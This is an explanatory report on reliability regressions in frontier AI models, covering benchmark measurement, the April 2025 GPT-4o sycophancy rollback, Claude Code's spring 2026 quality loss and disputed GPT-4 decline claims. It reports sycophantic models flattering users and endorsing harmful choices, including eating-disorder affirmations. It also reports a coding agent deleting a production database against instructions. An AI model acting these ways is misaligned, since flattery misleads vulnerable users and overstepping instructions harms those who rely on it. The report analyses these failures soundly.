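# Persistent failures and reliability regressions in deployed frontier AI models

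## What a reliability regression is and what benchmarks measure instead

A reliability regression occurs when an AI system becomes less dependable in use after a change to it: more erratic, easier to throw off course, harder to predict, or more damaging when it fails. The term comes from software engineering, where a regression occurs when a new version fails at something the old version did correctly. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Nearly every generation scores higher than the last on capability benchmarks, which measure a model's average success on fixed sets of tasks. Yet some kinds of error persist from one generation to the next, and some updates make the product worse for users.

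*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people in which the most common worry about AI was unreliability, including false statements and the work of checking for them. The paper also lists incidents, such as Replit's coding assistant deleting a production database despite instructions that forbade it.

### How a deployed model is made and changed

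A product such as ChatGPT or Claude is a stack of layers that developers change at different times.

Developers first pre-train a large neural network to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across an enormous body of text. The choice of text affects how the model later behaves. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it began releasing in September 2026, OpenAI attributes part of the model's better conduct to the make-up of its pre-training data. A poor choice of text could presumably make behaviour worse, though in their published post-mortems OpenAI and Anthropic attribute failures to later stages.

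Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company first fine-tunes the base model on ideal responses written by humans or existing models. It then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and an update makes highly rated responses more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. Their relative weights shape the model's final behaviour, so adding a signal that is useful by itself can weaken the influence of an older one.

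The harness is the software around the trained model that supplies its instructions, tools and memory. It also includes settings such as how long the model reasons before it answers. A harness can make a good model give worse answers. In spring 2026, three changes that Anthropic made to its coding product lowered the quality of the answers but did not affect direct access to the same models, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

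The serving infrastructure, meaning the chips and software that run the model for millions of people, can go wrong even when the trained model has not changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes in unusual detail how this happened. On 5 August 2025, a routing error began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs. The error affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first. The share rose after a routine load-balancing change on 29 August and reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server, and their follow-up messages tended to go to the same server.

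Deployments on 25 and 26 August introduced two more bugs. One occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that hardly fitted the context, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in the answer to an English question. The other was in the compiler that translates the model's code into instructions for the chip. The software chooses each token from a shortlist of the most probable candidates, and a shortcut for finding them sometimes left out the most probable one. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

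Finally, developers ship updates under an unchanged name. Between May 2024 and May 2025, OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, each with new post-training. OpenAI brought GPT-6 Luna to ChatGPT's free tier on 7 October 2026, and a new version dated 29 October was meant to answer more briefly and flatter less. Its answers to HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health questions, were about 12% shorter. But the new version made more factual errors than the old one on all six of OpenAI's metrics, as Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reported from the company's addendum to the system card (the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and known failures).

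OpenAI gave the factual error rates only in a chart, so their size is hard to judge, but the health scores are more precise. Although the model's name did not change, its HealthBench score fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100 after adjustment for length, and its score on the harder variant fell from 27.2 to 22.8. On a companion test of mental-health conversations, the score fell from 51.73 to 48.68, with a standard error of about 0.97 for the new version. If the old score has a similar error, the drop is a little over two standard errors of the difference, which is probably more than noise.

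### Regressions, persistent failures, rollbacks and withheld models

A regression is a change after which a system does worse at something than its predecessor did. Whether a change counts as a regression can depend on which earlier version is the baseline. The 29 October version of GPT-6 Luna is a regression in factual accuracy from the 7 October version, but an improvement on the August model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which Infobae notes had higher error rates.

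A persistent failure is a kind of error that recurs across several model generations despite attempts to remove it. It need not get worse, and may even become rarer. For example, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which follows 15 agents (models that act through tools over many steps), reports that the newest models break the task's rules less often overall in simulated customer service, but that wrong charges and refunds remain the most common violation.

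In a rollback, a developer responds to a regression by withdrawing the update and restoring the earlier version. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025, found that the model had become noticeably more inclined to please its users, and began rolling the update back on April 28.

Developers sometimes find a regression before release. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model was better at complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits set by users, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Withholding a model protects the public from the regression, but it leaves outsiders with little evidence beyond the developer's own tests.

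### What a capability benchmark reports

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a typical agent benchmark. It tests customer-service agents for an online shop and an airline. A second language model plays the customer. The agent talks to it, consults a policy document and uses tools that read or change a database. At the end, a program checks whether the database matches the one correct outcome and whether the agent gave the customer the necessary information. Each run scores one or zero, and the headline figure is the average over all tasks.

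That average omits a lot about how an agent behaves. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could process a return without the customer's explicit confirmation, which the shop's policy forbids, and still receive a score of 1. Rabanser and colleagues add that accuracy alone cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate, or a harmless formatting error from a deleted file. Standard benchmarks also rarely report whether rewording the instructions changes the result. The average itself is often based on little data. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticises the common practice of reporting only first-attempt success, often from a single run.

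Every such score also depends on the harness as much as on the model. The clearest example comes from ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation's set of unfamiliar turn-based games, all of which humans can solve without instructions. Players are scored on how efficiently they act as well as whether they finish. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which the foundation published on 3 September 2026, reports that the model's best score was 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another.

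The foundation's Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own model, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations so that earlier work remains usable. The two best scores come from different reasoning-effort settings, but the gap does not depend on that difference.

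| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At the same effort setting, switching harnesses changes the score by 36 to 81 points. The score varies widely with effort in the Standard harness but barely changes in the Provider Adapter harness.

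Comparing scores from different harnesses produces false trends. Several outlets compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored in the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrected the comparison, including in the site's own coverage, to 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a very large increase. The same mistake could also create a false regression. A successor that scored 80% in the Standard harness would seem worse than Astra if compared with the 99.9%, even though it had improved on Astra's 62.7%.

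### One attempt and eight attempts

Researchers who want to know more than the average run each task several times. Two measures summarise the results. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all *k* succeed. For an agent that succeeds with probability *p*, independently on each attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* and pass^k = *p*^*k*.

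If *p* = 0.9, the chance that eight attempts all fail is 0.1⁸, or one in a hundred million, so pass@8 is practically 100%. The chance that all eight succeed is only 0.9⁸, or about 43%. With a single attempt, both measures equal the ordinary success rate.

In practice *p* is unknown, so testers estimate pass^k by running a task *n* times, counting the *c* successes, and calculating the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain only successes. This share is C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. If nine of ten runs succeed, the estimate for two attempts is 36/45, or 80%. The benchmark figure is the average of these estimates across tasks.

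Yao and colleagues explain that pass@k suits programming, where automatic tests can pick the one good solution out of many. They proposed pass^k for work like customer service, where an agent has to get the same request right for each person who makes it.

The 43% figure depends on the assumption that attempts are independent. Two agents can both average 90% on the same ten tasks but have very different pass^8 scores. If one agent completes nine of the tasks every time and never completes the tenth, its pass@8 and pass^8 are both 90%. If the other has an independent 90% chance of success on every attempt at each task, its pass@8 is nearly 100% and its pass^8 is 43%. Only the first agent's users can learn which task to avoid giving it. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) gives the general rule that when attempts share some condition that makes them succeed or fail together, pass^k is at least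 as high as the simple formula predicts. A large gap between the two is a reason not to treat the attempts as independent.

In Yao and colleagues' original results, GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, completed about 61% of the shop tasks on one attempt but about 25% in all eight attempts. If it had had a 61% chance of completing every task, it would have completed about 2% of them in all eight. So the model must have completed some tasks almost every time and others rarely, with unpredictable results on the rest.

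A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. The best-known series comes from the evaluation organisation METR. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) describes METR's time horizon as the task length at which first-attempt success falls to 50%. Researchers estimate it from a curve fitted to results on shorter and longer tasks.

### Two meanings of reliability

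People often call a system reliable when it rarely fails, so one that succeeds 99.9% of the time is more reliable than one that succeeds 99% of the time. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses a stricter definition, repeatable success, and measures it as the share of tasks an agent completes in every repeated run. Under both definitions, an agent becomes more reliable only by succeeding more often.

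The other meaning concerns the failures themselves. Rabanser and colleagues take it from aviation, nuclear power and car-making, and break it into four parts: consistency (the same behaviour under the same conditions), robustness (steady performance when conditions shift), predictability (confidence that matches results) and safety (limited harm when something goes wrong). They measure these with twelve metrics. An agent that fails the same task every time counts as consistent, and its failures are easier to plan around. In *New Paper*, the essay that accompanied the research, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan compare a reliable agent to a dependable coworker, who gets the same thing right today and tomorrow and admits to being unsure. They concede that the choice of parts is somewhat subjective, and that consistency can be unwelcome, for example in a writing assistant that produces the same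 story every time.

The rest of this report uses "reliability" in this second sense and calls the first "success rate" or "accuracy". A time horizon at 80% or 99% therefore measures success rate, however high the percentage. GPT-6 Luna's lower health scores are a regression in accuracy, but they do not show whether its errors also became harder to predict.

Rabanser and colleagues accept in principle that the distinction stops mattering once the success rate is high enough, but they set that threshold at 99.9% to 99.999% for agents that work unsupervised where the stakes are high. Below that, the kind of error still matters. An agent that handles 10,000 refunds a day with 99% accuracy gets a hundred wrong, and its accuracy is the same whether those customers wait an extra day for their money or the agent charges them twice.

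## The GPT-4o update withdrawn for sycophancy, April 2025

A sycophantic model tells users what pleases them at the expense of the truth or their own interests. Capability benchmarks rarely detect this because tasks such as maths problems don't involve a user who hopes for a particular answer. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, made the model so sycophantic that OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

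### From release to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. It expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it in advance. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time.

Users complained right away. One asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report the exchange in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. More worryingly, when a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations to celebrate hunger pangs and dizziness, ChatGPT wrote them, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and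 urged impulsive actions.

Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. This reduced the flattery quickly, but the fault lay in the trained model, whereas with Claude Code in spring 2026 it lay in the software around the model. On Monday 28 April, OpenAI began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

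OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, explained briefly that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. OpenAI's longer account of 2 May covered the training, the checks and the decision to launch.

The version that OpenAI restored was sycophantic too, though less so. Staff called the withdrawn update HH and the restored one, from late March, GG. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not want to go back further because GG was better at maths, science and coding than earlier versions. Sam Altman, the chief executive, admitted on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. HH was live for only a few days,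 so it can hardly account for all of these cases.

### How one more reward can reverse a preference

After supervised fine-tuning on example answers, the model goes through reinforcement learning, which makes it more likely to produce the kinds of answer that score well on the reward signals. If flattering answers score even slightly higher than candid ones, the model can learn over many rounds of training to flatter users routinely.

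The April update combined several changes, including attempts to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour the more agreeable answer. The company believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and did not publish the weights.

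An invented example shows how this can happen. A user asks whether to put their savings into the cereal café. One answer explains the risks and the other calls the idea brilliant. The primary signal scores the candid answer higher, and the approval signal scores the flattering one higher. If *w* is the share of the total reward that comes from approval, then

total = (1 − *w*) × primary score + *w* × approval score.

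| | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Primary score | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Approval score | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Total, *w* = 20% | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Total, *w* = 30% | 0.65 | 0.69 |

The candid answer scores higher overall as long as *w* is below 25%. Above that, training favours flattery, even though the primary signal still scores the candid answer higher.

The example also shows why changes that look harmless one at a time can do damage together. Suppose *w* is set to 20% and another change cuts the candid answer's lead on the primary signal from 0.2 to 0.1. The candid answer stays ahead under either change alone, but the flattering answer wins under both, because the smaller lead lowers the tipping point from 25% to about 14%, which is below *w*.

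Memory may also have contributed. OpenAI had seen cases in which a user's stored memories made sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence of a broad effect. MIT EECS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, published later, reports that the context of a conversation increased how much models mirrored a user's outlook only when it revealed something about the user's politics.

### Why the release checks passed it

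OpenAI checked each update in several ways. Offline evaluations tested it on fixed sets of maths, coding and chat tasks. Safety evaluations mainly covered harm that a malicious user might cause and bad answers on subjects such as suicide. Expert testers tried the model by hand. Finally, in an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users.

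The offline results generally looked good, and so did the A/B test. Four employees told the Times that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back daily. But OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

A larger A/B test would probably not have helped, because the test measured user approval and the new reward signal had just trained the model to increase it. A test that shares a bias with the training signal will tend to favor the same fault, however many people take part.

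Accounts of the hands-on testing differ. OpenAI wrote that some testers thought the model "felt" slightly off but were more concerned about tone and style, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to prolong conversations and validate users, and three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If those employees are right, OpenAI had found the problem before release but gave the metrics more weight than the team's objections. OpenAI concedes that it launched the update because of positive signals from users, and that this was the wrong call.

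### What OpenAI changed

On 2 May, OpenAI promised to consider blocking a launch over behaviour problems, including hallucination and unreliability, even when the A/B test looks good and the only evidence against the model is testers' judgement. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release checks, give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. It also promised to announce small updates and describe their known limitations.

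The GPT-6 Luna update of October 2026 gives mixed evidence on whether OpenAI kept these promises. OpenAI disclosed the rise in factual errors, as it had said it would with known limitations, but still launched the update.

### Sycophancy in later models

OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, to be less sycophantic by scoring its answers for sycophancy in conversations resembling real use and using the scores as a reward signal. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports offline test scores of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o, 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model and 0.040 for its reasoning model, where lower is better. In early tests with real users, the fast model gave free users sycophantic answers 69% less often than GPT-4o did, and paying users 75% less often.

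These are large improvements, but OpenAI used its own sycophancy scores to both train and test the model, so part of the offline gain may be specific to those scores. The results from real users are better evidence, though OpenAI called them preliminary. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that penalising noticeable sycophancy teaches a model to flatter people without their noticing, and that this is more dangerous in the long run. The essay accepts that subtler flattery is a big improvement on the crude kind in the short term.

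An independent test from October 2026 gives some support to this worry. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) asked 106 models about 20 personal decisions with two defensible options, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow. Each model had to answer yes or no, and the test covered both options so that the model's own preference would cancel out. Compared with a neutral question ("Is Willow the better choice?"), adding "right?" to a statement made GPT-3.5 Turbo agree 4 percentage points more often. It made GPT-4o agree 8 points less often, and GPT-6.1 Sol 28 points less. Among Claude models, the effect went from 7 points more agreement to 39 points less.

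Newer models seem to resist users who seek agreement. But when the user wrote "I've settled on Willow. Is it the better choice?", agreement rose by 24 points on average, and in 105 of the 106 models. GPT-5.6 Luna agreed 28 points less often after "right?" and 48 points more often after "I've settled on", although both prompts reveal the same preference. Parikh warns that if developers trained their models on requests phrased roughly like the "right?" question, a test that uses only that phrasing will make the models seem to be no longer sycophantic.

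The trend towards resistance also depends on how the neutral question is worded. It is much weaker when the question names both options and disappears when the question is "Should I go with Willow?" A more robust result is that nearly every model, old or new, agrees more with a tentative "maybe?" than with a confident "right?", by 21 to 30 points depending on the wording. Parikh could not distinguish a "no" from a refusal to choose, so the test measures only how often models agree.

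Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found no evidence that models have become more balanced in the arguments they offer. They sent 60 opening messages from people leaning one way on a decision to 54 models from eight companies, then had another model count the considerations for and against that leaning in each reply. All 54 models gave more supporting considerations than opposing ones. This imbalance has grown slightly since 2024, but the trend is not statistically significant.

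In 2026, Anthropic reported an average sycophancy score of 1.60 for Claude Opus 5.5 on a scale from 1 to 10, down from 1.77 for Opus 5, according to *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026). The score covers unprompted excessive praise, agreement and contrition. The difference is weak evidence of progress because both scores are close to the bottom of the scale and have no confidence intervals.

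Long conversations are another weakness. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared ChatGPT-5 with GPT-4o in 14 scenarios of 20 turns each and found substantial negative behaviour even in the updated models. Two research assistants graded the responses. The same API gave opposite results two months apart, so one audit may be a poor guide to the product people use later.

The most pessimistic result comes from a Stanford team that retested 50 known quirks of language models on 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Gubailovsky (2026), in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, reported for the Russian magazine TechInsider that nearly half the quirks had practically disappeared, but sycophancy was one of three that had grown stronger. A news summary is weak evidence of an increase, especially given Conlon and Schwardmann's roughly flat trend. Still, no independent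 test cited here shows that sycophancy has disappeared. Developers have reduced the crude flattery of April 2025, but current models still tend to take the user's side.

### A process error, or a result of training on approval?

The case for a process error is that OpenAI lacked one test, restored the earlier version in about a day, and cut its sycophancy score by nearly two-thirds once it trained against the problem. A process error explains the severity of the April update well, but it does not explain why GG was also sycophantic or why models from eight companies all favour the user's initial leaning.

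The alternative explanation is that people reward agreement, so training models on their approval keeps producing it. Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Science*, tested 11 AI models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, and found that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In experiments with 2,405 participants, a single sycophantic exchange made people less willing to apologise or repair a relationship, according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*. Yet participants rated the sycophantic answers as better and were more willing to use the model again, according to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint. Co-author Cinoo Lee told the Associated Press that a more neutral tone made no difference to the harm, as reported in ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated*. A developer could therefore remove the gushing language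 without reducing the harm.

Commercial pressure also favors sycophancy. After GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, some users complained that the new model was colder. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

But users do not always prefer more flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann had 1,500 people make decisions, some with an ordinary chatbot and some with one instructed to be more sycophantic. Participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable. They also liked GPT-5.2 better than the older GPT-4o. Even the ordinary chatbot was measurably sycophantic, but on average it still moved people's decisions away from their initial leanings, probably because it also gave them useful information.

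These findings are compatible, because Cheng and colleagues compared sycophantic answers with non-sycophantic ones, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared ordinary sycophancy with a higher level of it. People may like agreement only up to a point. In that case, user complaints would correct an extreme like HH, but approval would still favour moderate sycophancy.

Sycophancy may also have sources other than users' ratings. Parikh also tested four openly published training pipelines, none of which had access to ChatGPT's thumbs ratings. In all four, post-training made the model agree more with a preference the user had stated. The sharpest rise, from 19 to 42 points, came in one model at a stage that trains on pairs of better and worse answers. So the evidence supports blaming OpenAI's process for the severity of the April update, and post-training more generally for the sycophancy that remains.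 It is still unclear how much the thumbs signal contributed. To measure that, OpenAI would have to train the same update with and without the signal and publish the comparison.

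## Claude Code's loss of quality in spring 2026, and unconfirmed complaints about other models

The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 was a fault in the trained model. A year later, programmers complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had become forgetful and careless, although its underlying model apparently had not changed. Fortune (2026) reports that several heavy users cancelled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Stella Laurenzo's analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files, published on GitHub, intensified the debate while Anthropic was still disputing the claims, according to TechDefused's *Anthropic pushes back on claims of Claude degradation as user complaints mount*. On 23 April 2026, Anthropic published a postmortem that traced the complaints to three changes in Claude Code and two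 related products.

### The three changes

Claude Code sends the model an effort setting with each request, which governs how long the model reasons before it acts. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it set the default to high. Some users then waited so long for answers that the program seemed to have frozen, and the extra reasoning used up their allowances. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default to medium, which in its own tests had given slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the medium default, and on 7 April the company changed it back to high.

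Anthropic made this change deliberately and explained it in a message inside the program. In the same postmortem, it writes that it never intentionally degrades its models. That is consistent with the change only if the default effort doesn't count as part of the model, and this distinction does little to help users whose code got worse.

The second change went wrong by accident. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation history, so the reasons for earlier edits and commands stay available to the model. To save work, Anthropic's servers also cache a processed copy of recent input. The cache expires after a period of inactivity, and the servers then have to process the whole history again. On 26 March, Anthropic shipped an update to reduce this work. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the old reasoning once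 and then carry on as usual.

A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn. Once a session had been idle for an hour, the model could see only its latest block of reasoning for the rest of the session. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, even the reasoning behind the current step disappeared. For example, if the model had ruled out one explanation for a crash and started work on another, a few turns later its edits would still be in the history but the reasons for them would not, and it might return to the rejected explanation. Users saw Claude forget things, repeat itself and make odd choices of tool. The deletions also stopped the cached copy from matching the history, which Anthropic believes is why some people's allowances ran out faster than expected.

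The bug got past human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test, and Anthropic's own use of the product. It appeared only in sessions that had sat idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard for staff to reproduce. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed it on 10 April. The company later ran its automated reviewer on the faulty code, giving it the related repositories as well. The reviewer found the bug when using Opus 4.7 but not Opus 4.6, so in this one case a more capable model might have prevented a regression.

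The third change came with Opus 4.7 on 16 April. That model tends to write at length, so Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt that limited it to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. While investigating the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did, using a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. Anthropic did not explain the drop in its postmortem, but noted that Opus 4.7's wordiness makes it smarter on hard problems. A model can use what it has written about its findings and plans in later steps, and a tight word limit probably leaves it with fewer notes to use.

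That 3% is the postmortem's only measurement of the damage. Anthropic gives no figure for the harm from the lower effort setting or the caching bug, or for the share of users affected, so outsiders cannot tell how much worse Claude Code became.

### Why it looked like one long decline

| Change | In force | Models | Users exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Those who kept the default |
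| Earlier reasoning deleted on every turn | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Those who resumed a session after an hour |
| Word limits in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Probably anyone using these models in Claude Code |

A programmer who kept the default settings and left sessions open over lunch would have got somewhat worse answers from 4 March, and the assistant would also have become forgetful from 26 March. The word limits would have made the tool worse again on 16 April, after six days with none of the three faults. A colleague who chose high effort and started a new session for each task might have noticed nothing until then. Users therefore reported very different symptoms, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes. Anthropic writes that the combined effect looked like broad, inconsistent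 degradation, and that it had trouble at first distinguishing the reports from the usual variation in feedback. Outsiders could easily have concluded that the model was slowly getting worse.

Anthropic says the three changes did not affect its API, which gives companies direct access to the models for building their own software, or the systems that run the models. All three causes lie outside the models' weights, the numbers set during training, though Anthropic does not mention the weights. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about language models, concluded that the models themselves did not cause the problems.

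A benchmark run through the API, with its own instructions and effort setting, would have missed all three faults. Even one run inside Claude Code could easily have missed the caching bug unless a test session sat idle for an hour. A steady benchmark score is therefore weak evidence against complaints about a product.

### The server faults of 2025

The serving infrastructure errors described in Anthropic's September 2025 postmortem did reach API customers, but how many were affected depended on where they bought access. According to Anthropic, the routing error reached 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at its peak, but only 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service Bedrock and less than 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. The other two bugs did not affect those clouds. A benchmark run on Bedrock would therefore have shown almost nothing about the quality Anthropic's direct customers were getting.

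The 2025 and 2026 episodes lasted about the same length of time. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public record of the earlier incident, marks the problem as resolved on 17 September, 43 days after the first bug appeared. In 2026, Anthropic removed the last of the changes 47 days after making the first.

In both years, something unrelated hid one of the bugs. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the software sometimes dropped the most probable token in a setting where it should always have chosen it. Different steps of the calculation used different numerical precision and could produce different results for which token was most probable. The engineers added a workaround, which also hid the separate compiler bug until August 2025, when they fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround. The compiler bug appeared or disappeared depending on how many requests the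 chips processed together and whether debugging tools were on.

Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. When complaints jumped on 29 August 2025, Anthropic did not immediately connect them to the load-balancing change it had made that day.

Anthropic then promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous quality tests on its production systems. About six months later, its evaluations again failed at first to reproduce the problems users reported. Testing the servers would not have helped, because they were working properly in 2026. Anthropic's newer promises are about the product. It said it would run a broad set of evaluations on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, gradually release changes that might lower quality, and have more staff use exactly the version that customers have.

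### The dispute over GPT-4 in 2023

Users have also been convinced of a decline that nobody could confirm. By July 2023, many people believed that GPT-4 had got worse since its release in March, and some suspected OpenAI of saving money on computation. OpenAI denied it. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) seemed to prove the users right. It compared the March versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 with the June versions, all of which OpenAI still offered through its API.

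GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June on 500 questions of the form "Is 17077 a prime number?", each with an instruction to reason step by step. Its average answer shrank from 821 characters to about four. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 7.4% to 86.8% over the same period.

However, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers were prime, so a program that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. They tested the same models on 500 composite numbers from the same range, each the product of two primes, with no small factors to give it away. The March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime", and the June version almost always guessed "composite". Even when a model reasoned step by step, it usually listed the possible divisors without dividing by any of them.

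Suppose the March version answers "prime" 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4% of the time, regardless of the number. Both would score 50% on a test with as many primes as composites, so the apparent collapse would come entirely from the choice of test numbers.

The coding result has a similar weakness. Chen and colleagues gave the models 50 easy programming problems and submitted the answers unedited to an automatic judge. The share of GPT-4's answers that the judge accepted fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running. Narayanan and Kapoor object that the test penalised this extra text without checking whether the code itself had got worse.

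Results on the other tasks did not show a general decline either. GPT-4 directly answered 5% of a set of sensitive questions in June, down from 21%, and it resisted a popular jailbreak (a prompt to get around a model's restrictions) much more often. Its success rate on visual puzzles rose by about 2 percentage points. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, James Zou, one of the study's authors, said it was very difficult to tell in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

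Narayanan and Kapoor explain the findings by separating capability from behaviour. A capability is something a model can do, though a particular prompt may not bring it out. Models acquire capabilities in pre-training, which is too expensive to repeat for each update. Developers fine-tune models far more often, which affects which capabilities a given prompt brings out. On this view, the study showed changed behaviour and no loss of capability. In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) said that, in short, the change meant users needed slightly different prompts.

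The objection refutes the claim that GPT-4 had become less capable, but it does not show that the complaints were mistaken. Narayanan and Kapoor write that changed behaviour can hurt users as much as lost capability, because prompts that took a long time to work out may stop working. The new formatting in June was a regression for any application that ran GPT-4's code automatically, because it would have broken the application. The prime-number result was not a regression for anyone, since neither version could do the task. The Claude Code faults of 2026 also fit this distinction between capability and behaviour, because the models kept their capabilities while faults in the surrounding product prevented users from getting the full benefit of them.

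Willison (2023) thought it more likely that people were noticing GPT-4's flaws now that the novelty had worn off. He also criticised OpenAI for changing its models without release notes. In 2026, he accepted that the complaints about Claude Code were based on real problems. The two sets of complaints were similar, but only those about Claude Code had a confirmed cause, so complaints alone could not reliably distinguish the two cases.

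### Codex, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra

Some investigations find several small faults and no main one. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, drew complaints after the GPT-5-Codex model launched on 15 September 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes OpenAI's investigation, in which the company moved all its staff to the same setup as customers, removed more than 60 switches that turned features on and off, and tested every recent version of the program and each type of hardware.

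Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, so the team took it out of service. A bug made the model switch languages in the middle of an answer in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. When a conversation nears the model's length limit, Codex replaces it with a summary. The team also found that performance declined with each summary in a session, and that a growing share of sessions used them. Tests of the prompt changes from the previous two months found no regression.

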